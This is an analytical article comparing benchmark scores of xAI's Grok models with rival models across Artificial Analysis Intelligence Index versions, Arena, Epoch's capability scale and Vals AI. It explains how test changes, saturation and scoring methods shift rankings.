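On Epoch's scale, Grok 4 scored 147.1 and Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9. If Grok 4.20 falls between these earlier and later xAI models, it would be 7 to 9 points behind GPT-5.4 (156.2), slightly ahead of GLM-5 (146.5) and about level with Kimi K2.5 (148.4). That would put xAI fourth or fifth among labs, close to its position on the Intelligence Index.

Epoch's figures suggest a longer delay, however. Grok 4.3 Beta, xAI's model from April 2026, scored slightly below the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier in August 2025. The uncertainty is large, with Epoch giving ranges of 146 to 155 for Grok 4.3 Beta and 147 to 156 for GPT-5. On the same scale, Grok 4 only tied with OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so xAI's lead in July looks smaller than it did on the Intelligence Index.

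Vals AI, another company that tests models independently, also found very uneven results. Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* gives the model an overall accuracy of 47.65%. This is close to Artificial Analysis's score of 48 only by coincidence, since the two companies use different sets of tests. Grok ranks in the bottom half on 12 of the 17 tests listed, including 78th out of 79 on one, but it ranks 34th out of 138 on another. These rankings include models released since March, so they can't show where Grok stood then.

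### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement between Arena and Artificial Analysis comes from how hard their questions are. Arena's text users ask everyday questions and want help with writing or advice, and any leading model can handle most of these requests well. Voters therefore see little difference between the answers, and the ratings are close together. Artificial Analysis picks tests that the best models still often fail, so its scores are more spread out.

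Votes also reward different things than exams with an answer key, because a voter may not know whether a confident answer is true. Grok earned points on the hallucination test by declining questions, but a voter who sees "I don't know" beside a plausible answer may well choose the plausible one. An answer's position on the screen can also affect votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from chat sessions that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these voters favored the answer on the left. It now corrects for this.

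Grok's gaps in factual knowledge matter less in search, where a model with web access needs to find good pages and summarize them.

Other models' ranks also depended on the evaluation method. Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's text leaderboard but was 4 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 shared first place on the index but ranked sixth on Arena's leaderboard.

On code, however, Arena's users ranked Grok even lower than Artificial Analysis's coding tests would suggest. The weakness appeared under two very different methods, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. Grok's good text ranking mainly shows that users found it pleasant and useful to talk to, which the Intelligence Index barely measures.

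### Behind the leaders, or competing on something else?

The Decoder concluded that Grok 4.20 couldn't keep up with the top models. gu-log agreed that it trailed them but still called it "a pretty solid pick" for people who want low cost, few invented facts and room for long documents. In gu-log's view, xAI had stopped trying to win on test scores alone and was selling speed, price and reliability.

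Grok's price was less of an advantage than it seemed. GLM-5 scored slightly higher and cost about the same to run. Google's budget model, Gemini 3 Flash, roughly matched xAI's flagship on two measures at a quarter of the input price and half the output price. In CodeSOTA's copy of the text leaderboard, it is 6 points behind Grok's reasoning variant, which is within the margin of error. Epoch rates it at 150.7, higher than Grok 4.3 Beta.

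xAI's own older model was a rival too. CodeSOTA lists Grok 4.1 with reasoning at $0.20 and $0.50, and its text rating of 1472 implies that it would win almost half its comparisons with the new one. A customer who only wanted a good conversation had little reason to pay ten times as much for input.

Speed and a low hallucination rate were better reasons to choose Grok 4.20, for example for a service that has to respond quickly and can pass difficult questions to a person. But most of the evidence from March suggests that xAI was behind Google and OpenAI at building capable models, and these two strengths don't show otherwise.

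Neither xAI nor Musk seems to have responded publicly to the scores. The closest thing to a reply is how sellers described the model. Google Cloud advertises "industry-leading inference speed", "reliable agentic tool calling" and "strict prompt adherence", which match Grok's best results from Artificial Analysis, and doesn't mention its overall score. Two models were faster, though, and the claim about tool calling fits phone support better than office work. Office work is where xAI's next model, Grok 4.3, improved most. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis gave it a GDPval-AA rating of 1500, 321 points above the April revision of Grok 4.20.

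## Can the 48 be compared with earlier and later scores?

The 48 is directly comparable only with other scores on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. The company changes its tests so often that the same model can get very different scores. Grok 4 scored 73 in July 2025, 65 in November and 42 on version 4.0. Grok 4.3 scored 53 in April 2026 and 38 on the next version in June.

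### Why Grok 4 went from 73 to 42

In July 2025 the index was at version 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. Two of its tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, were school competition mathematics. In August and September the company dropped both and added a newer mathematics test, IFBench, AA-LCR, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom. Grok 4 scored 53.7% on IFBench, which alone lowered its average.

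Version 4.0 then removed the remaining mathematics test, which had been one of Grok 4's strengths. Design for Online, which copied Artificial Analysis data in May 2026, lists a mathematics score of 92.7 for Grok 4 and an overall score of 41.5. Grok 4 scored much lower on the new tests, with an office-work rating worth about 24 points out of 100 and 41% accuracy on factual questions.

The 41.5 also puts Grok 4.20 Beta's gain over Grok 4 at about 7 points, rather than the 6 that the rounded totals suggest.

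Comparing top scores from different versions of the index can hide progress. Grok 4 led with 73 in July 2025, and the top score at the end of version 3.0, half a year later, was also 73. By then, several models had overtaken Grok 4, which scored only 65 on that version.

### What each version changed

The last column of the table gives the total weight of tests whose questions or answers Artificial Analysis counts as private. The figure for version 4.0 relies partly on inferred weights.

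| Version | Began | Added or upgraded | Removed or replaced | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 19% |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, τ²-Bench Telecom, Terminal-Bench Hard | 18% |
| 4.1.1 | August | New grader for three tests, new τ³-Banking data | – | 18% |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, corrected AA-LCR | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
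| 4.3 | September 7 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, harder CritPt, revised AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 60% |
| 5.0.1 | November | CritPt regraded | – | 60% |

Two small updates in September, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, changed only the judges and the way Artificial Analysis calculates Elo ratings.

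Saturation was one reason for the changes. A test is saturated when the best models all score about the same, even if those scores are well below 100%. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June because it no longer separated the leading models, although Grok 4.20 had the top score in March with only 82.9%.

In March, the best models scored under 20% on CritPt, the physics test. By October, with corrected questions and a tool for running code, leading models could solve 30 of its 70 problems on every attempt. Artificial Analysis (2026) kept only the other 40 in version 5.

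The company also wanted the index to reflect longer tasks. In AA-Briefcase, a model works on business projects that span several simulated weeks and thousands of files. In AutomationBench-AA, it carries out office routines across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, and gets no credit if it breaks a rule. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes.

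Based on the inferred weights, tests in which a model acts over many steps made up about 42% of version 4.0. Their share rose to 50% in version 4.1, fell to 40% in September, when a test of long documents was added, and rose to 60% in version 5.

The third reason was gaming. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in its announcement of version 4.2 that private questions make it harder for labs to tune a model to the test. It released that version early, ahead of the planned version 5, because new models were arriving so quickly.

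### Grok 4.20's best results drop out

Grok 4.20 Beta scored its three highest percentages in March on phone support, GPQA Diamond and IFBench. In the reconstruction of its total, these tests contributed 18.7 of the 48.5 points, although they had about a fifth of the weight. Artificial Analysis dropped two of them in June and the third in September.

Removing GPQA lowered every model's score but probably had little effect on Grok's rank, since Google's and OpenAI's models did better on it than Grok. Removing IFBench and the phone support test mattered more, because Grok was ahead of both companies' models on those. Version 4.1 also cut the weight of the non-hallucination rate, Grok's other strong point, from 6.25% to 4%.

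xAI's next model, Grok 4.3, scored 53 on version 4.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57. On version 4.1 the same two models scored 38 and 46, so the gap grew from 4 points to 8.

Version 5 contains none of the ten March tests in its original form. It includes successors to four of them (AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam) and omits the other six.

### Does Grok 4.20 have a later score?

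The best available figure is 26 for the April revision, from a German-language Artificial Analysis page that compares it with a median of 28 for models at similar prices. The figure has no version number. It can't be from version 4.0, where the revision scored 49, and it is probably from before version 5, because the median for that price range had reached 43 by December.

An August copy of LLMBase lists 38.0 for the same revision, which is probably a mistake. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the version then in use, and the two models are unlikely to have tied. Grok 4.3 had led by 4 points on version 4.0, mainly because it did better on office work, and the new version gave office work more weight.

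Artificial Analysis does not seem to have scored Grok 4.20 on version 5. Its current page on the April revision has a dash in place of an index score.

### From the April revision to Grok 4.6

The April revision of Grok 4.20 scored 49.3, only 0.8 points above the March build. LLMBase lists its results on seven tests. Under the inferred weights, better office work added about 1 point, while worse results on phone support and command-line tasks subtracted 0.8. Small gains in science and a lower hallucination rate made up most of the net gain. That gain is within the index's margin of error, so the revision was not clearly better overall.

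Grok 4.3 followed on April 30 with a score of 53, according to Artificial Analysis. Office work was again the main cause of the increase, with a higher GDPval-AA rating accounting for about 2.7 of the 4 points gained. Its accuracy on factual questions rose and its non-hallucination rate fell, but the two changes canceled out because version 4.0 weighted them equally. On version 4.1, which counted accuracy twice as heavily, the same changes would have raised the score by about 0.3 points.

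In July, Grok 4.5 scored 54 on version 4.1 and took fourth place. That was 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the same version, but only one point higher than Grok 4.3's launch score, which came from a different version. According to Artificial Analysis, Musk said the new model has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor.

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on August 12, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 63, and Claude Fable 5, with 62, scored higher. Artificial Analysis said the model's strengths were in agentic work rather than "static reasoning". It had the second-best rating for office work and one of the top two scores for customer support. Those strengths suited the index, which gave half its weight to agentic tests.

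Artificial Analysis put the gain over Grok 4.5 at 5 points, although the two launch scores differ by 7. A chart in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 at 56 instead of 54, which accounts for the difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also each gained 2 points since their earlier results. Three labs are unlikely to have improved their existing models by the same amount at the same time, so the likelier cause is version 4.1.1, which introduced new graders that month. Even a change in the third digit of the version number can therefore shift a score by more than the margin of error.

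### Where is xAI on version 5?

Grok 4.6 scores 31 on version 5.0.1, half its August score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, in a copy from early December. Its individual results and the published weights give 30.9, so the total is easy to check:

| Test | Weight | Grok 4.6's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo of 1538) | 15% | 51.9 | 7.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 67.0 | 3.4 |
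| GDP.pdf | 5% | 17.2 | 0.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 46.2 | 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 60.3 | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 21.5 | 2.2 |

The tests on which Grok 4.6 did best were dropped or made harder, much as had happened with Grok 4.20. GDPval-AA was dropped, and Terminal-Bench became far harder. The model scores 88.0% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench but 17.2% on version 4.0. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks done at the command line, it passed about 6 of 210 attempts.

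When version 5 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, 27 points more than Grok 4.6 has now. Three tests new in that version, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for 17 points of that gap. Grok 4.6's drop could mean that xAI had tuned it to the older tests, but Opus 5.5 is also a newer model, so the two aren't directly comparable. A fairer check would be how much GPT-5.6 Sol, which equalled Grok 4.6 in August, lost on the new tests.

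Grok 4.6 is no longer xAI's latest model. In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive within three to four weeks, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Artificial Analysis now recommends Grok 4.7 over Grok 4.6, but its Grok 4.6 page doesn't give the newer model's score. When version 5 of the index launched on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so any Grok model on the index that day scored 50 or less.

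Grok 4.8 was still in training on November 10. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that xAI had rewritten much of its training software, which Musk gave as one reason for the delay.

### Rank and distance to the leader

The simplest way to compare scores from different versions is to look at how far each model was from the leader at the time.

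| Model and date | Version | Score | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.0 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 3.0 | 65 | 73 | 8 |
| Grok 4, January 2026 | 4.0 | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta, March 2026 | 4.0 | 48 | 57 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3, June 2026 | 4.1 | 38 | 60 | 22 |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 4.1 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| Grok 4.6, December 2026 | 5.0.1 | 31 | 58 (October) | 27 |

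The gaps show that xAI nearly caught up with the leaders in the summer of 2026, which can't be seen from the scores alone. But they are only a rough guide, because a point is not the same size on every version. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.

Rank doesn't have this problem, but it depends on when rivals release their models. Grok 4.5 was fourth on July 8. Within eight days, two OpenAI models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had passed it, dropping it to seventh, according to the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Rank also doesn't show how much better the leaders are.

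The effort setting also affects scores, even on a single version. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort level and 35 at its lowest, so a fair comparison uses each model's best setting or at least states which setting produced each score.

### Scales built for comparison over time

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to put models released years apart on one scale. The company's *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models.

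The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. In a common form of it, a model with capability c should get this share of a test right:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here d is the test's difficulty and a is its slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The Elo formula uses the same kind of curve, with an opponent in place of the test.

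If every slope is 1, two imaginary models with capabilities of 2 and 4 would score 88% and 98% on an easy test with a difficulty of 0. On a hard test with a difficulty of 3, they would score 27% and 73%. Their capabilities are the same on both tests, but the gap between their scores grows from 10 points to 46. A new version of the Intelligence Index can widen the gap in scores between two unchanged models in the same way.

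If some models have been tested on both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common, without anyone deciding in advance how hard each test is.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Barry (2026) changed the statistics behind the index in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, to estimate uncertainty better and allow direct comparisons between two models.

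These scales reduce each model to one general capability, so they poorly describe a model as uneven as Grok 4.20, which is strong at phone support but weak at office work. They also need enough overlap between old and new tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the method behind its index "just an early attempt".

Even so, such a scale avoids the worst mistakes of comparing launch scores. Grok 4.3 is 11 points ahead of Grok 4 on version 4.0, which covers both, although it scored 53 at launch and Grok 4 scored 73. Epoch's scale also puts Grok 4.3 ahead, though by less than the margin of error.
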